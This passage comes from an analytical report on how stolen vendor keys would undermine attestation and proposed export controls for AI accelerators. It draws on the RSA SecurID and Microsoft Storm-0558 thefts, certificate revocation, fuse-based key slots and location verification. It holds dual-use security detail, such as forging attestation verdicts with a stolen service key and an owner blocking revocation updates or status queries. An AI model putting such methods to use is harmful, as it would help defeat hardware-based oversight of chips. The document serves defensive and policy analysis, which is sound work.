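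An attacker could avoid duplicates by extracting a separate key for each impostor. The equipment is reusable, so the attacker would mainly need processors and time. At 15 minutes each, extracting 1,000 keys would take 250 hours, plus the time to move the interposer between servers. This would be a modest project for a company that already owns 1,000 servers, though a serious one for a hobbyist.

Stealing keys from Intel could be quicker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor they ship, though it says this is speculation. If Intel does, a break-in there could expose the keys of many processors at once, as a break-in at AMD might. Each key would have its own genuine identity, so there would be no duplicates to detect.

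## Master secrets stolen from RSA in 2011 and Microsoft in 2023

As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have stolen an accelerator vendor's device identity root key or the vendor's copies of the secrets inside its chips. The nearest evidence of what such a theft would involve comes from two thefts elsewhere in the computer industry. In 2011, intruders stole the secrets behind SecurID, a login device that RSA Security sold to companies and governments. In 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations.

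### The latest claims against Nvidia

Neither of the ransomware groups that named Nvidia in late 2026 is known to have claimed such a key. After The Gentlemen listed Nvidia, a company spokesperson said it had "found no indication that NVIDIA systems or networks were affected," according to *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak* (Velasco, 2026).

INC Ransom says its files came from a separate break-in. The group's own list of what it took, published in the Ukrainian news report *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (InternetUA, 2026), includes contracts and plans for new data centers but no signing or identity keys. A criminal group would normally advertise keys that valuable, although it might not recognize them among 650 gigabytes of files.

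Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes 16 days of unauthorized activity at Brev, an Nvidia cloud service. The intruders may have obtained keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines, though the investigation found no evidence of misuse. These keys can't identify a chip or sign an attestation report.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A spy agency with Nvidia's root key would keep quiet and probably use it sparingly. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft found out about its stolen key only because a customer noticed something odd in the customer's own mail logs.

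### How a SecurID token computes its codes

A SecurID token is a small device, often carried on a key ring, that displays a new number about once a minute. An employee types the number along with a password or PIN, so that someone who has learned only the password can't log in. The token has no network connection, and the employer's login server has to work out the same number independently:

1. RSA loads each token with its own secret number, called a seed, and keeps a record of which seed went into which token.
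2. RSA gives the customer a file with the seeds of the tokens it bought, and the customer loads the file onto its login server.
3. The token computes each code from its seed and the current time.
4. When the employee types the code, the server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed and compares the results.

The method of calculating codes was already public in 2011, so the system's security depended on keeping the seeds secret. A seed has no public half that can check codes without also being able to produce them, so the customer's server needed a copy of the seed itself. RSA still had its own copy, although logins did not require it once the customer had the file.

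### The theft and the attack on Lockheed Martin

RSA announced on March 17, 2011 that it had detected an attack on its systems and that the intruders had extracted information about SecurID, but it did not say what information. Darknet (2011), a security blog, relayed a report by the news site Ars Technica that RSA had at first denied that the theft would allow a "direct attack" on the tokens. Sources close to RSA told Ars Technica that the intruders had obtained seeds. The Cyber Safety Review Board later stated as fact that the intruders stole the secret keys used to generate the tokens' codes.

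A thief who has the seeds can compute a token's codes without touching the token. The thief still needs the user's password or PIN and has to know which token the user carries, but the second requirement is a weak barrier. If codes have six digits, only about 40 out of 40 million seeds would produce any given code at a given moment, so two codes from the same person would almost certainly identify the seed. Darknet wrote that SecurID had become equivalent to a basic password for the people who broke into RSA.

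Attackers then targeted Lockheed Martin, a large US defense contractor. RSA's executive chairman told a congressional committee in October that the company knew of only one attack on someone else in which the stolen information had played a part, and that the victim had reported that the attack failed (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). Infosecurity Magazine identifies the victim as Lockheed Martin.

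That record is reassuring, but it includes only attacks that somebody detected and reported to RSA. Coviello also defended RSA's decision not to disclose the full extent of the problem, saying that disclosure would have shown the hackers how to carry out further attacks. This is not very convincing, because the algorithm was public and the hackers presumably knew what they had stolen and how to use it. RSA's customers lacked that information when they had to decide whether to keep relying on their tokens.

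### What it cost to replace the tokens

Darknet says 40 million tokens were in use, and the Cyber Safety Review Board says they served tens of millions of users. The day after RSA's announcement, Schneier wrote in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked* that the tokens "have no upgrade path, and would have to be replaced" if the theft had compromised SecurID.

RSA first advised customers on strengthening their systems. It offered replacement tokens to high-risk customers only in June, after the attack on Lockheed Martin. EMC, RSA's parent company, recorded a $66.3 million charge for the expanded program in its *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly filing. The program covered monitoring of customers' transactions as well as new tokens. The charge cut the RSA division's gross profit margin to 34.6 percent, from 69.1 percent in the same quarter of 2010.

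At the end of June 2011, EMC had $81.3 million in reserve for the remaining work. StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012) reports that the company expected to release an unused part of this reserve worth about 0.1 percent of its $22 billion in annual revenue, or roughly $20 million.

RSA never disclosed how many tokens it replaced, according to the technology journalist Duncan. It probably replaced only a fraction of the 40 million tokens, because the $66.3 million charge comes to $1.66 per token and some of it paid for monitoring. RSA indicated that it had finished by August, about five months after its first announcement and two months after its offer. EMC expected the wider customer program to continue until the end of the year.

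Replacing accelerators would be far harder than replacing RSA's tokens. RSA could mail a customer a box of cheap tokens, and the customer only had to load a new file of seeds and hand the tokens out. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, typically sits in a server with seven others, and has its identity secret in fuses that nobody can rewrite. A vendor that lost the secrets of all its chips could hardly replace the chips, so its customers would probably have to keep using them without reliable attestation.

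### Which chip secrets exist outside the chip

An RSA customer could lock its tokens in a safe and still have the secrets inside them stolen, because another copy was on RSA's network. Likewise, an accelerator's fuses and tamper resistance protect its secret only against people who have to get it from the chip.

SecurID required some copies of its secret keys, but accelerators sign with key pairs, and both the vendor issuing a certificate and the verifier need only the public key. A chip could therefore generate its own key pair during manufacture without giving the factory any secret. There would then be no store of private device keys to steal, although the vendor would still have to guard the root and issuing keys it uses to certify the chips' keys.

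It is mostly unclear how far real accelerators follow this approach. Nvidia burns a device identity key into each GPU. If factory equipment generates that key, at least one copy briefly exists outside the chip, and the GPU's security depends on somebody deleting it. Nvidia does not appear to have said publicly where it generates the keys or whether it keeps copies.

A copy of the fused secret would also undermine the H100's attestation key, because someone who had the secret and knew the method could repeat the GPU's calculation on another computer.

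AMD probably keeps copies of its EPYC processors' secrets so that its server can recertify old chips after a security update. Nvidia doesn't need such copies for this purpose, because its GPUs certify their own new attestation keys.

The theft of a root key would also look different to investigators from the theft of stored device keys. A thief with the root key can create identities for chips that were never made, and the vendor could in principle expose these fakes by checking its production records. A thief with copies of device keys impersonates real chips, so the vendor can shut out the impostor only by revoking the identity of a genuine chip whose owner has done nothing wrong.

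Governments as well as criminals want bulk collections of keys. In February 2015, The Intercept reported on documents leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, which describe an effort by Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency to collect the secret keys of SIM cards. Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, put a key in each card and sent a copy to the phone company. Anyone who intercepted those copies could decrypt calls captured over the air without the phone company's help. Gemalto replied within a week that the agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said it had already introduced a secure system for sending keys to most customers, and that stolen keys would have worked only against older 2G networks. A week is a short time to investigate intrusions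 several years old, so the denial deserves some caution. The agencies reportedly targeted the transfer of keys between companies. Such transfers would also be a weak point for any accelerator vendor that generates secrets in one place and sends them to a factory in another.

### One Microsoft key and 22 organizations

Microsoft calls the group behind the 2023 theft Storm-0558, and it may include some of the people who robbed RSA. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible for the RSA break-in. Duncan recorded that some observers in 2011 doubted a government was behind that break-in, since the thieves could have sold the data to whoever attacked Lockheed Martin. Google's link makes a state-backed group more plausible, though the Board does not publish the evidence for that link.

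The stolen key signed login tokens, which are unrelated to RSA's devices. When someone signs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system checks the password and issues a login token, a short signed file that names the user. The mail service checks the signature and opens that user's mailbox without asking for the password again. Someone with the signing key can write a login token in another person's name without the password.

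Storm-0558 used the key in May and June 2023 to enter mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, and a member of Congress on the Armed Services Committee. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its system for business accounts replaced signing keys automatically, but employees replaced them by hand in the older system for personal accounts. After manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing those keys. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active, and the 2016 key still worked two years after its planned retirement.

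Even so, the stolen key should have opened only personal accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single web address that listed the valid public keys for both personal and business accounts. But it failed to update the software that programs use to check login tokens so that the software could distinguish the two kinds of key. As a result, the mail system accepted business-account tokens signed with a personal-account key. Storm-0558 could therefore use the stolen key to enter practically any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

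### Detection, recovery and the missing explanation

The State Department caught the intrusion on June 15 because it had paid for extra logging and written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. Most victims had not bought the premium service. When the Commerce Department learned that it was a victim, Microsoft could turn on the extra logs but could not recover the earlier ones, so the department could not fully reconstruct the intrusion.

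Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. The Board says Microsoft discovered the forged login tokens on June 26 but elsewhere says it invalidated the key on June 24, so the order is uncertain. Microsoft blocked the stolen key within about 11 days of the State Department's report, and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 return to phishing. Microsoft could act this quickly because it ran the mail service that accepted the forged tokens.

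The revoked key also helped investigators. Microsoft's identity system no longer signed with it, so every new signature from that key had to come from the intruders. The owner of a stolen key that is still in normal use doesn't have this advantage.

Microsoft had much less success finding out how the key had left its systems. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023, it announced that Storm-0558 had probably used an engineer's compromised account to reach a file that recorded a signing system's crash in 2021 and contained the key. Microsoft soon realized that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

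When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. The Board considered this worse than an explained theft, because Microsoft could not tell whether it had closed the way in. Microsoft also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. It sensibly moved its replacement keys to infrastructure that it thought safer, but it could not be sure they were secure without knowing how the first key was taken.

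The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred," and noted that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft is a bigger and more experienced operator of online signing systems than any accelerator vendor, so its failure gives reason to doubt that such a vendor would promptly notice a similar theft.

### Forged verdicts from an attestation service

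Customers who rely on Nvidia's remote attestation service check only its signature on a verdict. A thief with the service's signing key could therefore approve a computer that has no GPU, much as Storm-0558 forged Microsoft login tokens without knowing anyone's password.

How easily the thief could use the key depends on who fetches the verdict. If the customer sends the evidence to Nvidia and receives the verdict over an encrypted connection, the thief also has to break into that connection. If the server's operator fetches the verdict and passes it on, a dishonest operator with the stolen key can give the customer a forged verdict.

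Microsoft's mistake with the two kinds of account could also happen with AI hardware. If a vendor lists keys for test systems and finished products at the same web address, every customer's software has to check which key may sign which kind of verdict. A program that accepts any listed key would let someone with a stolen test key approve real machines. There is no public evidence that Nvidia's service has this flaw.

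Forged attestation verdicts might be harder to detect than forged login tokens. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's own mail servers, which recorded the access. Customers check verdicts on their own computers, so Nvidia might never see a forged one. Nvidia could make detection easier by recording every verdict it issues and letting customers look theirs up, since a forgery would be missing from the record. The Board similarly thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion by checking for login tokens that its own system would not have produced.

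Once Nvidia knew about the theft, it could replace the service's key much faster than a key in a chip, because it would only need to change its own servers and the public key it lists. Customers whose software had saved the old public key would remain exposed until they removed it. Customers who had already sent model weights to a falsely approved machine could not get them back. Customers can avoid relying on this key by running their own verifier, but they must then keep its software and trusted root certificates up to date.

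## Revoking and replacing keys in hardware already in use

After a theft, a vendor has to revoke the stolen key and replace it. How hard this is depends on where signatures are checked. A verifier outside the machine can look up whether a certificate has been revoked and reject it, regardless of what the machine's operator wants. But a chip that checks its own firmware will accept the stolen key until an update revokes it, and the operator can decline to install that update.

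| Method | Who must act | On an offline machine | On a machine that an adversary controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate status service or revocation list | The issuer marks the certificate, and each verifier looks it up | A verifier there has an old answer or none | Works if the verifier is elsewhere and insists on a fresh answer |
| List of forbidden boot files | Someone with an update key, usually Microsoft, signs the list, and the owner installs it | Forbidden files still start | The adversary can refuse the list |
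| Spare key slots in fuses | The device maker signs an update with a spare key, and the owner installs it | The stolen key still works | The adversary can refuse the update |
| Minimum version counter | The vendor raises the number, and the owner installs the new release | Old releases still start | The adversary can refuse the release |
| Physical replacement | The owner buys and fits new hardware | Works | The adversary can keep the old hardware, but verifiers can reject it |

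With both AMD's versioned keys and Intel's recovery process, an update gives the machine a new key, and outside verifiers can then reject reports signed with the old one.

### Looking up a certificate

An issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates or run a service that reports the status of individual certificates, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Both approaches fail if nobody tells the issuer that a key has leaked, or if whoever verifies a certificate doesn't check whether it has been revoked.

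On the web, certificates often go unrevoked after their private keys leak. *Private key leaks* (Ferry and Valadon, 2026) matched 42,690 private keys exposed on GitHub and Docker Hub with 139,767 certificates. It found 2,622 certificates that were still valid but only 80 that issuers had revoked, and issuers had marked just three as compromised. A fifth of the valid ones had been exposed for more than two years. Ferry and Valadon sent thousands of emails and still had trouble reaching the owners. A chip vendor should do better, because it issues its own device certificates and can revoke one without first tracking down an outside owner.

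The checker also needs a rule for when it gets no answer from the status service. If it rejects the certificate, an outage at the service stops everyone's work, but if it accepts the certificate, an attacker can defeat revocation by blocking the query. Saving earlier answers makes outages less disruptive, but the checker can then keep relying on a saved "good" answer after the certificate has been revoked.

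### How Nvidia revokes devices and firmware

Nvidia's verifiers check the status of three certificate chains: the GPU's own chain, the chain behind the driver's reference values, and the chain behind the reference values for the GPU's stored firmware (the VBIOS). For each chain, the result gives the status of the certificates, the reason for any revocation, and whether the status answer contains the random number that the verifier sent with its query. An attacker can't replay an old answer if the verifier requires the numbers to match. However, the sample query in Nvidia's instructions omits the number, so anyone who recorded an answer like the sample one could reuse it for up to a day.

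If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. If the revoked certificate is in the chain for the reference values, the user must switch to a driver or VBIOS version that Nvidia has not revoked, so Nvidia can apparently withdraw one release while leaving others in use.

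Revoking the reference values does not stop the GPU from starting the withdrawn firmware, because the verifier, not the GPU, checks their status.

Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which in the general certificate standard is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. Nvidia's verifiers respond to a hold with a warning, and Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* uses the same status for reference values. A hold could be useful in the first days after a suspected theft, when a vendor doesn't yet know whether it has to disable a release that thousands of customers depend on.

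All this normally requires a network connection. In an isolated data center, the status query times out and attestation fails, even if the customer runs the verifier locally. Intel's local verifier for Nvidia GPUs also gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's service. Nvidia announced that from August 15, 2025 its attestation services would require an access key from a customer account, so an account problem could interrupt attestation too.

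For isolated sites, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of reference values and certificate status responses on the customer's premises and requires an agreement with Nvidia. Customers who build their own verifier can save status responses with the software described in Nvidia's *OCSP Client* and choose how long to keep them. If they keep them for a week, the verifier could continue to accept a revoked GPU for up to a week.

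An adversary who runs the server can block the verifier's connection to Nvidia, but cannot change a "revoked" answer to "good" without the status service's key. Nvidia's remote attestation service has separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown certificate and a failed status query, and it returns an empty result in all three cases. A customer who requires a positive result before sending data is therefore protected against a blocked connection.

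### Boards sold without the revocation chip

On some Nvidia boards, key revocation depends on a separate security chip, and Nvidia sold versions of those boards without it. Nvidia announced these versions in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a customer notice about a severe shortage of the chip, the CEC1712, which adds protections beyond those built into the GPU. To keep up supply, Nvidia offered the A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2 both with and without the chip. The part number shows which version a customer has.

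The boards without the chip lacked three functions:

- firmware attestation;
- key revocation;
- out-of-band firmware updates, which reach the board without going through the server's main operating system.

They kept secure boot, secure firmware updates, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and a setting that blocks updates from the operating system. Nvidia expected this to be enough for most customers. It told customers with special regulatory requirements or higher security standards to review the effect if they used the missing functions.

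Nvidia's judgment is reasonable for ordinary firmware bugs, since a board without the chip can still install a fix and reject the older version. It is much less reassuring if someone steals the firmware signing key. A board that can't revoke keys would presumably go on accepting the thief's firmware, and without firmware attestation its owner would have little chance of noticing. The protection against old firmware wouldn't help, because the thief could give the forgery a high version number.

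### Spare keys in fuses

Boot Guard's fuses hold the hash of only one root key, so MSI could not replace its leaked key on boards it had sold. A chip maker can avoid this problem by including room in the fuses for the hashes of spare keys.

Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and other machines, allow a signing key to be revoked and replaced. According to Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation*, Jetson Orin has room for three public keys and the newer Jetson Thor for 16. On Orin, the company that builds the finished product puts hashes of its keys into the chip's fuses during manufacture. If someone steals the first key, the company signs new start-up software with a later key and includes an instruction to revoke the first. The chip then sets a fuse that permanently revokes the old key.

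The last key on each module can't be revoked, even if it is stolen, presumably so that a mistake can't leave a device with no key. The spare keys also work from the start, because the chip accepts software signed with any unrevoked key. A company that keeps all its keys on the same server gains little from having spares, since a single break-in would expose them too.

On Orin, the device maker can revoke a key only if it set all three hashes during manufacture. Thor keeps a backup copy of its start-up software and does not revoke a key that the backup still uses. An over-the-air revocation therefore takes two updates, one for each copy.

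Hardware support alone is not enough either. The IGX Orin, a related Nvidia computer for industrial and medical use, also has room for three keys, but an early edition of Nvidia's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* said there was "no way to revoke a fused PKC key." Another edition explains how.

AMD uses two levels of key on its Versal chips, which customers can reprogram for particular tasks. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) explains that a Versal chip holds hashes of three primary keys. The owner can revoke two of them, but revoking the third leaves the chip unable to start. The owner can revoke the secondary key 255 times. Using the secondary key for frequent work is better because the owner can keep the primary keys locked away and bring one out only to approve a new secondary key.

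Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-center chips, also sets aside fuses for revoking keys. The version documented by the CHIPS Alliance has four revocation bits for conventional signing keys and 36 more for two kinds of key meant to withstand quantum computers. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the specification, which covers data-center GPUs. Nvidia does not appear to have published how many firmware keys an H100 can accept or revoke.

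### Minimum version counters

Revoking a key does not block old firmware signed with a different key that is still in use. To block that firmware, a chip can store a minimum version number in its fuses. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes such a counter for the company's automotive chips. The chip starts software only if the software's version number is equal to or higher than the minimum. After starting a higher version, the chip can raise the minimum.

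The number of fuses limits how many times the counter can be increased. At the factory, Nvidia writes an ordinary binary number, so seven fuses can represent any value from 0 to 127. Once the chip is in use, the counter can't increase in ordinary binary, because going from 1 to 2 means changing 01 to 10, which would require clearing a fuse. The chip instead sets one more fuse for each increase, so 32 fuses allow only 32 increases.

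The maker of the finished product must opt in before these updates happen in the field, and only software enforces that choice. An attacker could also raise the counter far enough to make the chip reject every genuine release, so Nvidia's start-up software can lock the fuses before the main operating system takes over.

Key revocation and version counters depend on each other. Without a counter, an attacker could undermine a revocation by reinstalling software from before the key was retired, so Nvidia requires Jetson Orin makers to turn the counter on. The counter doesn't stop a thief who has the signing key unless that key is also revoked.

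Neither protects against an owner who refuses to cooperate, since the owner can keep a chip disconnected and leave its fuses unchanged. The Open Compute Project's Caliptra specification states that a physical adversary "can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities."

### Forbidden boot files

Secure Boot's forbidden list can block a certificate or an individual boot file, but the motherboard has little room to store the list. After a flaw called BootHole became public in 2020, an update added 150 file hashes and three certificates to the list. The developers of shim, a small program that starts many Linux systems under Secure Boot, calculated that this took about 10 of the 32 kilobytes normally available. They responded by giving boot programs version numbers, so that one short entry could block every older release.

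Forbidding a file also disables anything that still needs it, including old recovery disks. Microsoft is therefore slow to forbid files, and attackers have used the delay. In March 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, a bootkit that worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers. It installed an old Windows boot file whose flaw Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft had not forbidden the old file, so Secure Boot still accepted its signature. In July 2026 ESET again reported vulnerable boot files that computers had continued to accept for years.

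### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft has been replacing the 2011 certificates that most PCs and many servers use for Secure Boot. One authorizes changes to the approved and forbidden lists, another covers Windows' own boot software, and a third covers boot software from other companies. The third also matters for graphics cards, which carry a small program that lets them draw on the screen before the operating system starts. A motherboard with Secure Boot on runs that program only if it trusts the signature.

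Two of the three certificates expired in June 2026, and the Windows one expired in October. Computers that have only the 2011 set can still start and appear to work normally, because motherboard firmware generally ignores the expiry dates. But their protection gradually goes out of date, because they can no longer receive additions to the forbidden list or new boot software that Microsoft signs only under the 2023 replacements.

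Only the holder of a machine's Platform Key, normally the manufacturer, can authorize a new update key, so Microsoft had to collect signatures from computer makers to complete the change. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or ended support, the machine's owner may have to update the key manually.

The 2023 set has separate certificates for third-party boot loaders and for graphics cards and other add-in hardware, so an owner can trust one without the other. Older cards still have firmware signed under the 2011 certificate. If a computer stopped trusting that certificate, such a card might show nothing until the operating system loaded, and some computers might not start at all. As of February 2026, there was apparently no plan to revoke it. Microsoft has therefore added new keys without removing the old one. This avoids breaking hardware but would not be enough if someone had stolen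 the old key.

### Eight certificate authority keys in October 2026

Software makers had to respond much faster in October 2026, after a researcher obtained the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Anyone with one of the keys could issue a certificate for any website. According to the disclosure page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys incorrectly, so since April 2025 anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates, without stealing anything. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that this took under a second. Some press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates*, nevertheless called it a leak.

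A person identified only as Wayne discovered the problem and proved it by signing a message with each of the eight keys. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on October 17, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. These companies could act within days because they send revocation data directly to users' devices.

Many other programs do not use revocation data, so their makers had to release new versions. The affected software included the certificate collections in Debian and Ubuntu Linux, the Go programming language, and tools for installing Python packages. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, also links to the removal of an eMudhra root from Mozilla's list of trusted authorities. Tom's Hardware warned that billions of older devices and software installations might remain vulnerable.

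Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari require website certificates to appear in public logs. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that Chrome found no rogue certificates in these logs, so attackers could not have used the compromised keys against those browsers. Other programs don't check the logs, and the disclosure page doesn't rule out attacks on them.

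The flaw could have affected AI hardware indirectly. An attacker who controlled a customer's network traffic could have impersonated the web address where Nvidia lists the public key for its attestation verdicts, and supplied a false key. This would have worked if the customer's software trusted the eMudhra certificates and did not check the logs. There is no sign that anyone did this.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

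The disruption caused by revoking a vendor's key depends on how many genuine chips have certificates that lead back to it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators, and the vendor certified 25,000 of them through each of four provisioning authorities. The numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic, since Nvidia (2023) lists two levels of issuing certificates below its device root.

| Compromised key | Genuine accelerators that fail attestation after revocation | Share of the fleet |
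|---|---|---|
| One device's identity key | 1 | 0.001% |
| One provisioning authority's key | 25,000 | 25% |
| The root key | 100,000 | 100% |

If a thief uses an authority's key to forge only ten devices, revoking the authority stops those ten, but it also stops 25,000 real accelerators that nobody tampered with.

Revocation could affect a larger share of servers than of accelerators. If each server has eight accelerators, the fleet has 12,500 servers. If the accelerators within each server share a certifying authority, the revocation affects 3,125 servers. If the company mixed accelerators at random, the chance that a server has none from the revoked authority is 0.75^8, or about 10 percent, so about 11,250 servers would contain at least one accelerator that fails attestation. A company can limit this damage by recording which authority certified each accelerator and grouping accelerators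 from the same authority in the same servers.

The vendor could also use more authorities. With 40 instead of four, revoking one would affect 2,500 accelerators, but the vendor would have ten times as many keys to protect.

Revoking the root is different because everyone who runs a verifier has to replace their stored copy of it. Any verifier that still has the old root will keep accepting the thief's forgeries.

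The revoked accelerators would still compute normally, so a company that doesn't use attestation might keep them. Replacing 25,000 of them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $750 million, and the vendor would have to find enough replacements. Nvidia's shortage of security chips shows that even one inexpensive part can delay production.

### Telling real chips from forgeries

After a root key or an authority's key is stolen, the vendor often does not have to replace the chips themselves, because the secrets inside the genuine ones are still safe. But it needs a way to recognize those chips and give them new certificates.

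A record made during manufacture would allow this. For each chip, the vendor would store the serial number and a hash of the device identity public key. After a theft, recovery could work as follows:

1. The vendor creates a new root key and delivers the public half to verifiers in a software update that does not rely on the stolen key.
2. It issues a new certificate for every public key in the record.
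3. Verifiers stop accepting certificates under the old root.
4. Each chip proves that it has the matching private key by signing a fresh challenge, as it does in ordinary attestation.

A forger can't get a new certificate for an invented chip because its public key is not in the record. Copying a real chip's serial number doesn't help, since the record links that number to a different key. Copying the real chip's public key as well doesn't work either, because only the real chip has the matching private key.

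The record would be small. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long, so the hashes for 100,000 chips would take up 4.8 megabytes. A verifier could keep the whole list and use it offline.

The hard part is making sure the thief hasn't altered the record. If the record is stored on the same system as the root key, an intruder could add forged chips to it before anyone notices the theft. Publishing a hash of the record at regular intervals would expose later changes, much as public logs expose false website certificates. The method also fails if the thief copied the chips' private keys from the vendor.

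Nvidia has not said whether it keeps a suitable record, although it would be surprising if a company that certifies each GPU kept no list of them. Nvidia would also need a way to deliver the new certificates. An H100 supplies its own device identity certificate, so it would have to replace the stored copy or change its verifiers to get the certificate from elsewhere.

### Google's new Android root

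Google has already moved much of Android to this kind of system. Android phones can attest that a key is in secure hardware and that the phone is running approved software. Banks and other app makers use these attestations to reject modified phones.

In the original system, manufacturers installed attestation keys at the factory. To protect privacy, at least 100,000 phones normally shared each key, so that a report could not identify one phone. People extracted some of these keys and passed them around online so that modified phones could pass as unmodified ones. Google adds leaked keys to a public revocation list, but because so many phones share each key, an app maker that checks the list also rejects the phones of honest owners.

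Newer phones generate their own key pair. The manufacturer sends the public half to Google, which uses it to recognize the phone and issue it short-lived certificates over the internet. Google requires this system on phones that launched with Android 13 or later. If one phone's key leaks, Google can stop issuing certificates to that phone without affecting other phones. The disadvantage is that phones need to go online periodically to renew their certificates.

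The newer system also made it much easier to change the root. In early 2026, Google began issuing certificates under a new root to phones that get them online. Owners didn't have to replace anything, but app makers had to add the new root to their verifiers or risk rejecting genuine phones. Phones with factory-installed keys can't switch to the new root, so app makers have to trust both roots for as long as they want to accept those older phones.

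## What a stolen key does to proposed controls on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but it has no dependable way to track a chip after it leaves the country. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Several proposed controls would use the chips themselves for enforcement. A chip could help prove its location, stop working when its owner lacks permission, or report how much computing it has done. These controls can all depend on signatures, so a thief with the right key could defeat them.

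### Where the chips are

Of the proposed controls, location verification is the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on the day of the hearing to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval they needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico describing it as his first sign of support. The act was not yet law as of December 5, but its chances look good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

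The Chip Security Act might not rely on keys. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lets the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits would count as such a measure. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement.

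The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

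Nvidia's plans have since made Foster's account more plausible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-compliance programs. Neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records will be used in Commerce Department audits and that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

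The software judges location partly from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. A delay puts an upper limit on distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a fresh random number and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later. The signal can't have traveled more than 1,000 kilometers each way, so whatever answered is not in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

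The delay shows where the answer came from, but that is the chip's location only if no other machine has the key that signed the answer. Signed location checks therefore depend on the chip's identity and attestation keys, and on the root key that certifies them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as open source, with a cryptographic check of each GPU's integrity. The owner could modify open-source software on the server, but not data that the GPU has already signed, so how much Fleet Intelligence can prove about a dishonest owner depends on how much of its report the GPU signs.

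### Permission to run

A usage license is a small signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update:

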